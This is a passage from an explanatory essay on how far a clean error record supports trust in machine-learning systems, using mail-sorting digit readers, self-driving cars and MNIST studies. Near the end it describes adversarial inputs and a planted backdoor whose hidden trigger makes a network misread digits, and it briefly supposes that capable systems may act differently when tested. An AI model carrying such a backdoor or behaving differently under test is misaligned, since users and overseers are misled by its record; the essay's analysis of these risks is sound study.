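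After 1,000 correct letters, the probability that the next letter will be right is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent. The probability that the next 1,000 will all be right is 1,001/2,001, barely more than 50 percent. In general, a long run of correct answers gives about even odds of another run of the same length.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same for running time. If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another thousand. They also applied the one-step formula to methods of building software. If a method has produced eight successful products out of eight, the ninth has a 90 percent chance of success. A postmaster who trusts a new digit network because other digit networks have done well is in roughly the same position,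 but must also assume that the new network is of the same kind.

The uniform prior is unrealistic. It treats a trained digit reader as equally likely to misread half of its digits as one in a thousand, which nobody who has seen the MNIST results believes. A prior that favours low error rates gives a better forecast, but the improvement comes from earlier evidence and not from the record, so someone has to defend that evidence. With the uniform prior, the Bayesian and classical methods almost agree on how long a clean record has to be. In the driving calculations by Zhao and colleagues, the two methods' answers differ by one mile.

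### Where testing runs out

For some systems the required record is too long to collect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

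Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in faults found in an experimental program. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later repair prevents fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

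A digit reader is easier to test because it can read stored digits without waiting for new mail to arrive. Butler and Finelli accept that very long tests may be feasible for a system that can process inputs much faster than they arrive in use. Even the Bell Labs demonstration machine, at ten digits a second, could have read three million stored digits in three and a half days.

The right answers are hard to establish. Three million digits make 600,000 ZIP codes, and at the keyers' speed of four seconds an image, one person would need about 670 hours to read them once. The two people who tried the Bell Labs test set also got 2.5 percent of the digits wrong. A single reading by people with that error rate cannot show that a machine errs less than once in a million, because most of the disagreements would be the readers' own mistakes.

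Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe this as a general change since their first paper. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the testing equipment and the checker of answers can be trusted. They also hold that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect. They reject the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses that other writers had attributed to them.

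### What earlier evidence can add

If the record alone is too short, the assessor also needs evidence from before it began. For example, an engineer may have verified a simple safety mechanism or run the system in simulation. A Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, but nobody can honestly say how plausible every possible error rate was. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets its design goal. Among the priors that fit this statement, the calculation then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

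Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least that safe. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, which is a quarter of the classical figure but still a very long test. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident of this beforehand needs 476 million.

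Bishop and colleagues ask how long we can expect the system to go on without a mishap, which is closer to what a user wants to know. Their method starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, the pessimistic case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. This table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs to forecast further operation without a mishap.

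| Length of the forecast, compared with the clean record | Prior confidence needed for a 90% forecast | Prior confidence needed for a 95% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The same length | 67% | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% |

Experience raises the assessor's confidence from 67 percent to 90 percent when the forecast is as long as the record, but adds almost nothing when the forecast is a hundred times as long.

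This method suits a cautious rollout, in which a small fleet's record justifies a slightly larger fleet. But the forecast covers a number of miles or letters rather than a length of time. With a fleet of constant size, a year without a mishap might justify five more years of operation. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, the same evidence covers only about another year and a half, because a larger fleet drives the forecast miles sooner. The method fits simple systems for which perfection is credible and, with some adjustment, rare mishaps early in the life of more complicated ones. It doesn't fit misread digits, since no one believes that a digit reader has no faults.

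Prior confidence can be misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong, and argue that risk estimates should include this possibility. In a hypothetical example from Strigini's workshop slides (2025), 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10 percent have one in a hundred. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong.

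Experience can greatly reduce this kind of risk. After 300 flights without an accident, the probability that the model is one of the bad ones falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the risk on the next flight falls to about one in 18,000. Three hundred flights cannot show that a model has only one accident in ten million flights, but they are quite good evidence that it is not one of the bad ones. Similarly, a few hundred correctly sorted letters are good evidence that a digit reader is not badly set up, but it takes many more to show whether it is better than its predecessor.

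### Errors that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that somebody notices every error, which is rarely true in ordinary use. The observed error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors people notice, so if users catch one error in five, an observed rate of 0.2 percent means a true rate of 1 percent. A larger record doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the observed rate more precise.

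Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a record with no complaints. If users catch a share c of the errors, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(c × n). For example, if they catch one error in five, 1,000 letters without a complaint support an error rate below 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent. If c is unknown, no number of letters without complaints supports any bound.

With mail, for example, c may be low because someone who was not expecting a letter won't miss it, and someone who receives a stranger's letter may throw it away. Complaints can also make errors look more common than they are, because people complain about letters that are merely late or that the sender addressed wrongly.

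The remedy is a random audit. The post office picks letters at random from all those the machine has sorted, and people work out the right code for each without seeing the machine's answer. Suppose they check 2,000 letters and find 20 wrong codes. The error rate is about 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 1.5 percent. The precision depends on the number of letters checked and hardly at all on the volume of mail, so 2,000 letters give about the same precision for a large country as for a small town. If complaints suggested an error rate of 0.2 percent over the same period, users report about one error in five. The post office can then use complaints to estimate the error rate between audits, as long as users keep reporting the same share of errors.

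Auditors misread letters too. If they get one in 200 wrong, about ten of the disagreements in a sample of 2,000 will be their own errors, which would badly distort a count of 20. This is why Lawson and colleagues wanted more than one person to read each image. Another solution is to post letters whose addresses the auditors already know. This removes the reading errors and tests the whole journey to the door, but the letters must be as untidy as real ones, or the test will be too easy.

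For some tasks the right answer is hard to establish even afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry on or makes it intervene, for example by braking. If the monitor lets the car carry on, later events usually show whether this was right. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been pointless. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends partly on how they model other drivers' behaviour.

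Salako and Muhammad also show that the kinds of error in a record matter. A log of 50,000 decisions might list two needless interventions and two missed dangers, or only a total of four errors. Someone who has only the total can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be conservative. A post office that records only "wrong code" has a milder version of the problem, since it cannot tell letters sent to the next street from letters sent across the country.

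### How long a record is long enough

How long a run of correct answers needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. Nabney and colleagues assessed a network that monitors sleep disorders. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, on 7,200 samples, but nobody had asked clinicians how harmful each kind of misclassification would be. Without that information, nobody can decide whether 7,200 samples were enough.

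For mail, the saving of five cents a letter described earlier sets the highest acceptable error rate. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of consecutive correct readings that would support it.

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for a misdirected letter | 5% | about 60 letters |
| $5 for a misdirected letter | 1% | about 300 letters |
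| $500 for a misdirected letter | 0.01% | about 30,000 letters |
| A death on the road | the human rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

A sorting office can collect the first two records before lunch and the third within days. One car driven 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years to collect the last. Mail is therefore a poor guide to how far we should trust experience elsewhere. The post office can learn from experience because the errors it makes while learning do little harm.

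When engineers can't collect a long enough record, they can try to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. Similarly, if the post office's directory catches nine wrong codes in ten, the network can make ten times as many errors for the same number of misdirected letters, and a record a tenth as long is enough. The independent safety monitors in self-driving cars don't shorten the test in this way. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well a monitor protects a particular car without testing them together, so the pair still needs the hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

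## When a good record carries over to new inputs

The calculations so far assume that past and future letters are random draws from the same population. But the people who write a post office's mail change over time, and the office occasionally replaces its cameras and software. Last year's error rate applies to next year's mail only if the mix of envelopes, the equipment that turns them into images of digits, and the network itself all stay roughly the same.

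### How the mix of inputs sets the error rate

Suppose we sort digits into kinds, for example by style of handwriting. Kind k makes up a share w_k of all digits, and the network misreads a share e_k of that kind. The overall error rate is then a weighted sum, in which the shares w add up to 1:

E = w_1 × e_1 + w_2 × e_2 + … + w_K × e_K

Suppose the network misreads 0.3 percent of digits in a familiar style and 20 percent in an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar style accounts for 1 percent of the mail, E is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.5 percent. If new residents raise that share to 20 percent, E becomes 0.80 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 20, or about 4.2 percent. The network makes errors more than eight times as often, although its error rate on each style has not changed.

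People usually stick to one style, so misread digits cluster in the same letters. This table treats errors within a letter as independent once the style is known.

| Share of mail in the unfamiliar style | Digits misread | Five-digit codes misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 14.6% |

In the last row, people who write in the unfamiliar style wrote more than nine in ten of the misread codes. Everyone else's mail goes astray as rarely as before, so a postmaster who asks long-standing customers may hear that the machine works fine.

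A postmaster who has recorded errors separately for each style can put the new shares into the formula and predict the rise in errors. The forecast will be rough, because a record of 10,000 digits contains only about 100 in a style with a 1 percent share, and 20 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 13 to 29 percent. If that style's share rises to 20 percent, the forecast for E therefore runs from 2.8 to 6.1 percent. For a style that never appeared in the record, the postmaster has no error rate to put into the formula.

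In 1992, NIST and the US Census Bureau held a competition for programs that read handwriting. Entrants received census workers' digits for training, and the organisers tested the programs on digits by high school students. Digits from both groups later went into MNIST. Programs that misread less than 1 percent of the census workers' digits misread about 10 percent of the students', while people misread only about 1.5 percent of the students'. The students had written less carefully and crossed their sevens more often.

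MNIST's makers mixed the two groups, which removed the change that had made errors about ten times as common. A good MNIST score therefore can't show how well a network would perform under that kind of change.

### New digits from the same source

The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered them by working out how the makers had cropped, scaled and centred the original NIST images. They refined their method until it reproduced the known MNIST images almost pixel for pixel, then used it to recreate the missing ones.

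Yadav and Bottou wanted to know whether 25 years of experiments had made the usual test set less reliable. If hundreds of researchers keep whichever network does best on the same 10,000 images, some of the chosen networks may just happen to suit those images. A version of LeNet-5 that misread 0.82 percent of the usual images misread 1.08 percent of the recovered ones. For a network with one layer of 800 units, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent, and for the best combination of networks in the study it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 percent. The networks stayed in almost the same order. Yadav and Bottou concluded that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a test set.

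The conditions here were close to ideal for a record to carry over, since the new digits came from the same groups of writers and were processed in the same way. Error rates still rose by a quarter to a third in these three examples, but a user who had relied on the old figures would hardly have noticed.

Yadav and Bottou also traced each digit to its writer. High school students wrote 5,001 of the usual test images, and only 48 census workers wrote the other 4,999. The census workers' digits are so neat that they cause few of the errors. If they caused none, LeNet-5's overall error rate of 0.82 percent would mean that it misreads 1.6 percent of the students' digits. A post office whose customers write like the students should therefore expect up to twice the published error rate, even if nothing else changes.

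Errors in the labels also limit what the record can show. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network to pick out 100 MNIST test images whose labels looked doubtful. They showed each image to five online workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. Fifteen labels were wrong by this standard, or 0.15 percent of the test set. The best combination of networks mentioned earlier disagrees with the labels on only nine images, so it must agree with at least six labels that most of the workers rejected. A program that read every digit as people do would disagree with all fifteen and get a lower score.

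Fifteen bad labels hardly matter for mail, but other collections have many more. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, and about 6 percent in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that larger networks reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more than smaller ones, so someone who chooses a network by its agreement with poor labels may choose the wrong one.

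### Handwriting from another place and time

Handwritten digits on mail are harder to read than MNIST digits. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all of the MNIST digits, but a noticeable share of the Buffalo postal digits look unrecognisable. A network's MNIST error rate would therefore underestimate its errors on the Buffalo digits, even if the change of writers caused no extra mistakes. The standard postal images also measure 16 by 16 pixels, so an engineer has to enlarge them before an MNIST network can process them, which changes how the strokes look.

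Researchers have also tested networks trained on MNIST or the postal digits on much older handwriting. The ARDIS collection includes 7,600 single digits from Swedish church records. Priests wrote the records between 1895 and 1970, according to *End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Historical Digit Strings* (2021).

*A Survey of Historical Document Image Datasets* (2022) reports that the best network trained on either American collection read only 58.8 percent of the Swedish digits correctly. Training on ARDIS itself raised this to 98.6 percent, so a network can read the Swedish digits well when it has been trained on their style. *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) attributes most of the errors to that style, a cursive gothic hand that varies widely in size and slant and is missing from the modern collections.

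An error rate of 41 percent is about twice the 20 percent in the worked example. If 1 percent of a post office's mail looked like the priests' records, that mail would add 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, more than the 0.3 percent from familiar digits. The result shows how far accuracy can fall when a network has learned from one narrow collection. Mail rarely looks like these records, though, and a commercial reader that has learned from many kinds of handwriting would probably do much better.

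### The camera and the software around the network

A network can be given unfamiliar images even if people's handwriting stays the same, because a change in the camera or in the programs that prepare the images changes the pixel values.

A change in the inputs can be too small for a person to notice and still make a network less accurate. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left MNIST's digits half a pixel off centre on average. They report that a network trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test. An engineer who fixed this bug in a sorting machine's centring program could therefore make a network trained on the off-centre digits less accurate.

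In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested larger changes by altering the MNIST test images in 15 ways, including blur, fog, noise, splashes, a bright stripe and a shift away from the centre. A simple convolutional network trained on clean digits read 99.22 percent of the clean test images correctly but averaged 91.21 percent over the whole benchmark, so its error rate rose about elevenfold. Most of the mistakes were on images that people find easy to read.

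They also trained the same network on digits altered in some ways to see whether this would help it read digits altered in other ways. This table shows the share of digits it misread.

| Alteration in the test | After training on clean digits | After adding the 30 other alterations | After adding this alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise from the camera ("shot noise") | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
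| Bright stripe | 8.5% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| Outlines only | 32.8% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Digit shifted off centre | 43.7% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Average over the benchmark | 8.8% | 7.4% | 0.9% |

A network trained on a particular alteration reads digits altered that way almost perfectly. Training it on 30 other alterations instead helps it read shifted digits but makes it much worse at reading digits with a stripe, and the average improvement is small. Engineers can therefore train a network to handle the faults they think of, such as a smeared lens, but this gives little protection against faults they haven't thought of.

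Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 alterations from a list of 31 and set their strength so that networks would struggle while people could still read the digits, so the average drop does not estimate the effect of an ordinary camera fault. Tests at several strengths are more useful to a post office, because they can show how dirty a lens may get before somebody has to clean it. *RECAP* (2026) tests networks trained only on clean digits against corruptions at five levels of severity.

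### Inputs that someone designs to mislead

Unlike an image altered by fog or smears, an adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong.

Such small changes can have a large effect because each unit in the first layer adds up 784 weighted pixels. Suppose all of a unit's weights have the same size, a, but some are positive and some negative. If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount d, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 784 × a × d. If electrical noise changes every pixel by d in random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by only √784 × a × d, or 28 × a × d. The deliberate change therefore moves the sum 28 times as far as the accidental one, though both look equally faint to a person.

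A track record on ordinary mail gives almost no evidence about such inputs, because accidental changes almost never line up in this way. The weighted sum doesn't help either, because an attacker can ignore the usual mix of inputs and keep submitting the kind the network handles worst. This pushes the overall error rate towards the largest e_k.

Some inputs don't resemble digits at all. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues produced images that look like nonsense to people but that networks classified with high confidence. A plain digit classifier has to choose among ten answers, and ordinary training doesn't make it give low scores to images unlike those it has seen. A mail or cheque reader that rejects only low-scoring images can therefore accept nonsense as a digit. LeNet-5's "rubbish" class was only a partial defence because it covered badly cut characters, which are just one kind of nonsense.

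Nobody gains much by fooling a mail-sorting machine, since anyone who wants a letter to go to the wrong place can write the wrong address. But a fraudster profits if a machine reads a $100 cheque as $700. If a bank and a post office ran the same network with equally good records, the bank would still have more reason to doubt that its record will hold.

Engineers can harden a network by including deliberately altered images in its training, but this may make it worse at reading images altered in other ways. In Mu and Gilmer's tests, three such networks made more than twice as many errors on the altered digits as the ordinary network. One of them read only 10 percent of brightened digits correctly, no better than guessing. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), training with random noise clearly improved accuracy on the same benchmark, while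 the usual hardening again did badly on some alterations. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares seven hardening methods, whose accuracy on brightened digits ranged from 63 to 98 percent. A buyer who knows only that a network is "robust" can't tell which of these results to expect.

### Current models and self-driving cars

A high score can hide mistakes on very similar inputs even in current AI systems, which are far more capable than any of the networks in the digit tests of several years ago. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

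The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent. Given several tries, they could solve every family, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably. One correct answer from such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model will answer a slightly different question correctly.

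Part of the fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong at least once. The figures therefore don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

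Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models that work with images.

Waymo's driverless cars are a real-world example. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles and, by the company's figures, had been in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. But Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that on November 5 three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then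 paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

The crash figures could be right despite the ban. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so the cars could handle them badly with little effect on the crash total. A crash count also leaves out cases where a car drives into a closed lane and hits nothing. Waymo had carried passengers on California freeways only since November 2025, although it had driven on freeways for years before.

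Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrective changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. By the rule of three, its cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000, and millions of miles on open roads don't count toward that total.

A safety record can also vary by location. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. The average therefore depends on where the cars drove,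 and it may not apply to a city outside the study.

### When a better network replaces the old one

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, so the current cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. The calculation in the previous section required one unchanging system to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is about that many miles, but it combines the records of many versions.

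*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes experiments in which people played an abstract game, new to all of them, with an AI system as their partner. They learned from experience when to trust the system. An update that made it more accurate could still make the team perform worse.

Suppose a sorting office uses a network that misreads 50 out of 10,000 digits, and 45 of those are crossed sevens. The clerks have noticed this and check every crossed seven, so only five errors get past them. A new network misreads only 30 digits, of which five are crossed sevens and 25 are slanted fours that the old network read correctly. The clerks still check only the crossed sevens, so they miss the 25 slanted fours. Although the new network makes 40 percent fewer mistakes, five times as many reach the mail.

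Developers can reduce this problem by training the new network with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old one didn't make. In the 2019 experiments, this made updates more compatible with users' experience while keeping accuracy high. However, a strong penalty can keep the new network from becoming as accurate as it could. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the penalty to each user, since different users have experience with different cases.

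A post office can also run both networks on the same stored images before switching. In this example, they disagree on 70 digits, of which the old network alone misreads 45 and the new one alone misreads 25. The clerks need to look at only those 70 to see which network is better and which of their own habits to change. Under a test given by Yadav and Bottou, the new network is better with 95 percent confidence if the difference between the two counts is at least 1.7 times the square root of their sum. The difference is 20 and the threshold is about 14, so the new network passes. Comparing the networks on the same digits is much more precise than comparing two separate error rates.

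All this depends on someone telling the post office about the update. If a supplier replaces the software overnight without telling the clerks, their record is of a network they no longer use.

### Noticing a shift without the right answers

A random audit can reveal a higher error rate, but it takes time because people have to determine the right answers. In the meantime, a computer can monitor every letter for signs of change. It can track image brightness, stroke thickness, the frequency of each digit, the share of digits the network rejects, and the share of codes that match no address in the directory.

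For example, suppose the network normally rejects 9 percent of digits. In a batch of 10,000, the rejection rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an alarm set at 9.9 percent would rarely go off by accident. If the network rejects 40 percent of digits in the unfamiliar style, the alarm will sound once that style grows from 1 percent of the mail to nearly 4 percent, well before it reaches the 20 percent in the worked example.

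This alarm doesn't work if the network is confidently wrong about unfamiliar digits. Suppose it rejects only 9 percent of them, the same share as for familiar digits. The overall rejection rate then stays at 9 percent even as unfamiliar digits become more common and the share of misread digits rises. These errors most need catching because the clerks don't see them either.

Other signals can also miss errors or raise false alarms. If the network misreads equal numbers of fours as nines and nines as fours, the count of each digit doesn't change. A rise in codes that don't match the directory may mean that the network has got worse, or only that the directory lacks a new street. A monitor that compares each week with the one before can miss a slow change, because no single week looks unusual. It needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the month of the machine's last audit.

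Monitoring images cannot detect that the right answer has changed if the images themselves look familiar. In parts of Europe, people write a 1 with such a long upstroke that it can look like an American 7. If more of them start sending letters, their 1s may look just like 7s already in the record, and the network will read them as 7s with its usual confidence. The mistake can be found only by someone who knows which digit the writer meant, or from an address that fits one reading and not the other.

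Monitors are therefore more useful for choosing which letters to check than for confirming that the machine is still accurate. A random audit of 2,000 letters contains only about 20 in a style that makes up 1 percent of the mail, too few to measure its error rate precisely. The post office can add several hundred letters from any group that the monitors flag and have people read those too. It then has to weight each group's error rate by its true share of the mail, as in the formula above, or the extra letters will make the machine's overall error rate look higher than it is.

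## What correct answers cannot reveal about a network

An audit of real mail measures how often a network misreads the digits people write, but it reveals much less about the rule the network follows. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible 28-by-28-pixel images, a number 237 digits long. MNIST contains 70,000 images, and two networks can give the same answers on all of them while following different rules.

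Most of the other images look like static and will never appear on an envelope, so most disagreements between the two rules are harmless. A disagreement matters when the network later receives inputs on which the rules differ. That can happen because an irrelevant clue accompanied the right answer, because chance decided which rule the network learned, or because somebody planted a hidden rule. More capable systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

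### Right answers from the wrong clue

A shortcut is a clue that goes with the right answer in the examples but has little to do with the task. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

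*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reproduces the problem using digits, in a test called Colored MNIST. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a network that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75 percent of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of one set of training images and 90 percent of another. In the test images they reversed the link, so colour matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

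| Network | Accuracy on the training images | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Training that discourages clues whose link to the label varies | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour. A buyer who compared the three networks on new images coloured like the training images would probably choose it, but it would get five out of six answers wrong after the reversal. Testing on a million more images coloured this way would not change the buyer's choice.

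The errors in such a test would contain a warning, though. Colour and label disagree in 10 to 20 percent of images of the old kind, and a network that goes by colour gets most of those wrong. Anyone who sorted the errors by colour would see the pattern, but they would have to suspect colour first.

The training method in the middle row favours clues whose link to the label is the same in both sets of training images. Shape meets this condition because it matches the label 75 percent of the time in each set, whereas colour matches more often in one set than in the other. If colour had matched equally often in both, the method could not have distinguished the shortcut from the real clue. A post office that wants this protection therefore needs examples from several offices and scanners, and any shortcut must match the label more often in some of them than in others.

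Colored MNIST exaggerates the danger, because the researchers made colour a better clue than shape by making some of the labels wrong. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports shortcuts that nobody had created on purpose. It compares a neural network with an older type of classifier at recognising objects in photographs. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as horses.

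To see what each system responded to, the researchers worked backwards through its calculation, dividing the output score among the pixels. They displayed each pixel's share in a heatmap. For the neural network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, it highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags among the collection's 9,963 photographs.

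The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This ordinary test of inputs and outputs confirmed a suspicion they had formed through inspection.

The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the uniform blue strips that software had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only with a program that sorts heatmaps into groups.

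Heatmaps can also mislead in the other direction. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detected Covid in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the collections used for positive and negative examples, and cautions that it is usually unclear how a highlighted feature contributes to a decision. A bright patch is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to run a test like the one with the Ferrari.

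### Equally accurate networks that differ by chance

The random weights a network starts training with usually come from a number called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on the same photographs with the same method, changing only the seed. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested them on heavily altered photographs and on a separate collection of familiar objects in varied settings.

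| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy on pixelated photographs ranges from about 15 percent for a network two standard deviations below the average to about 24.5 percent for one two standard deviations above it. Accuracy on ordinary photographs showed no clear relationship to accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a buyer could not have used it to pick the better network.

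D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but follow different rules. They distinguish this from cases like Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is the best clue in the training data, so every network trained on that data would tend to learn it. When a method is underspecified, a network with the right rule may score as well as the others, but nothing in the method favours it.

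Equally accurate networks can give different answers even on ordinary inputs. On average, two of the 50 networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs. Detecting this requires a record of every answer, not just the total number of errors.

The same team found a similar problem in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the final stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

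If a post office's supplier retrains the same design on the same digits, the result is a new network, which might read clean digits as well as the old one but smeared digits much worse.

D'Amour and colleagues propose stress tests, each of which checks one specific behaviour that users need. A tester can score each group of inputs separately, use inputs from a different source, or change one detail that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. The buyer can then choose whichever of several equally accurate networks does best on these tests, so requiring the behaviour need not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, stress tests cover only the differences that somebody thinks to test.

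A post office could also run several networks and give a clerk every digit on which they disagree. This would catch many errors that depend on a network's random seed, but not those caused by a shortcut that all the networks share, because they would agree on the wrong answer.

### Behaviour that somebody planted

A dishonest supplier can train a network to give wrong answers on inputs the supplier chooses. Researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor and the feature that sets it off a trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in an MNIST digit reader. The trigger was a small bright mark in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. The network misread 0.48 percent of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50 percent for an honestly trained network of the same design. When the mark was present, it gave the wrong answer it had been trained to give more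 than 99 percent of the time.

A buyer who tested both networks on MNIST would have had no reason to prefer the one without the backdoor. Years of sorting mail would not reveal the backdoor either, because the mark doesn't appear by accident. In the weighted sum from the previous section, marked images have an error rate close to 100 percent but a share of zero until someone starts sending them. The network's record on ordinary inputs is therefore accurate, but a bank customer who knew about the mark could make the network misread a cheque by adding it.

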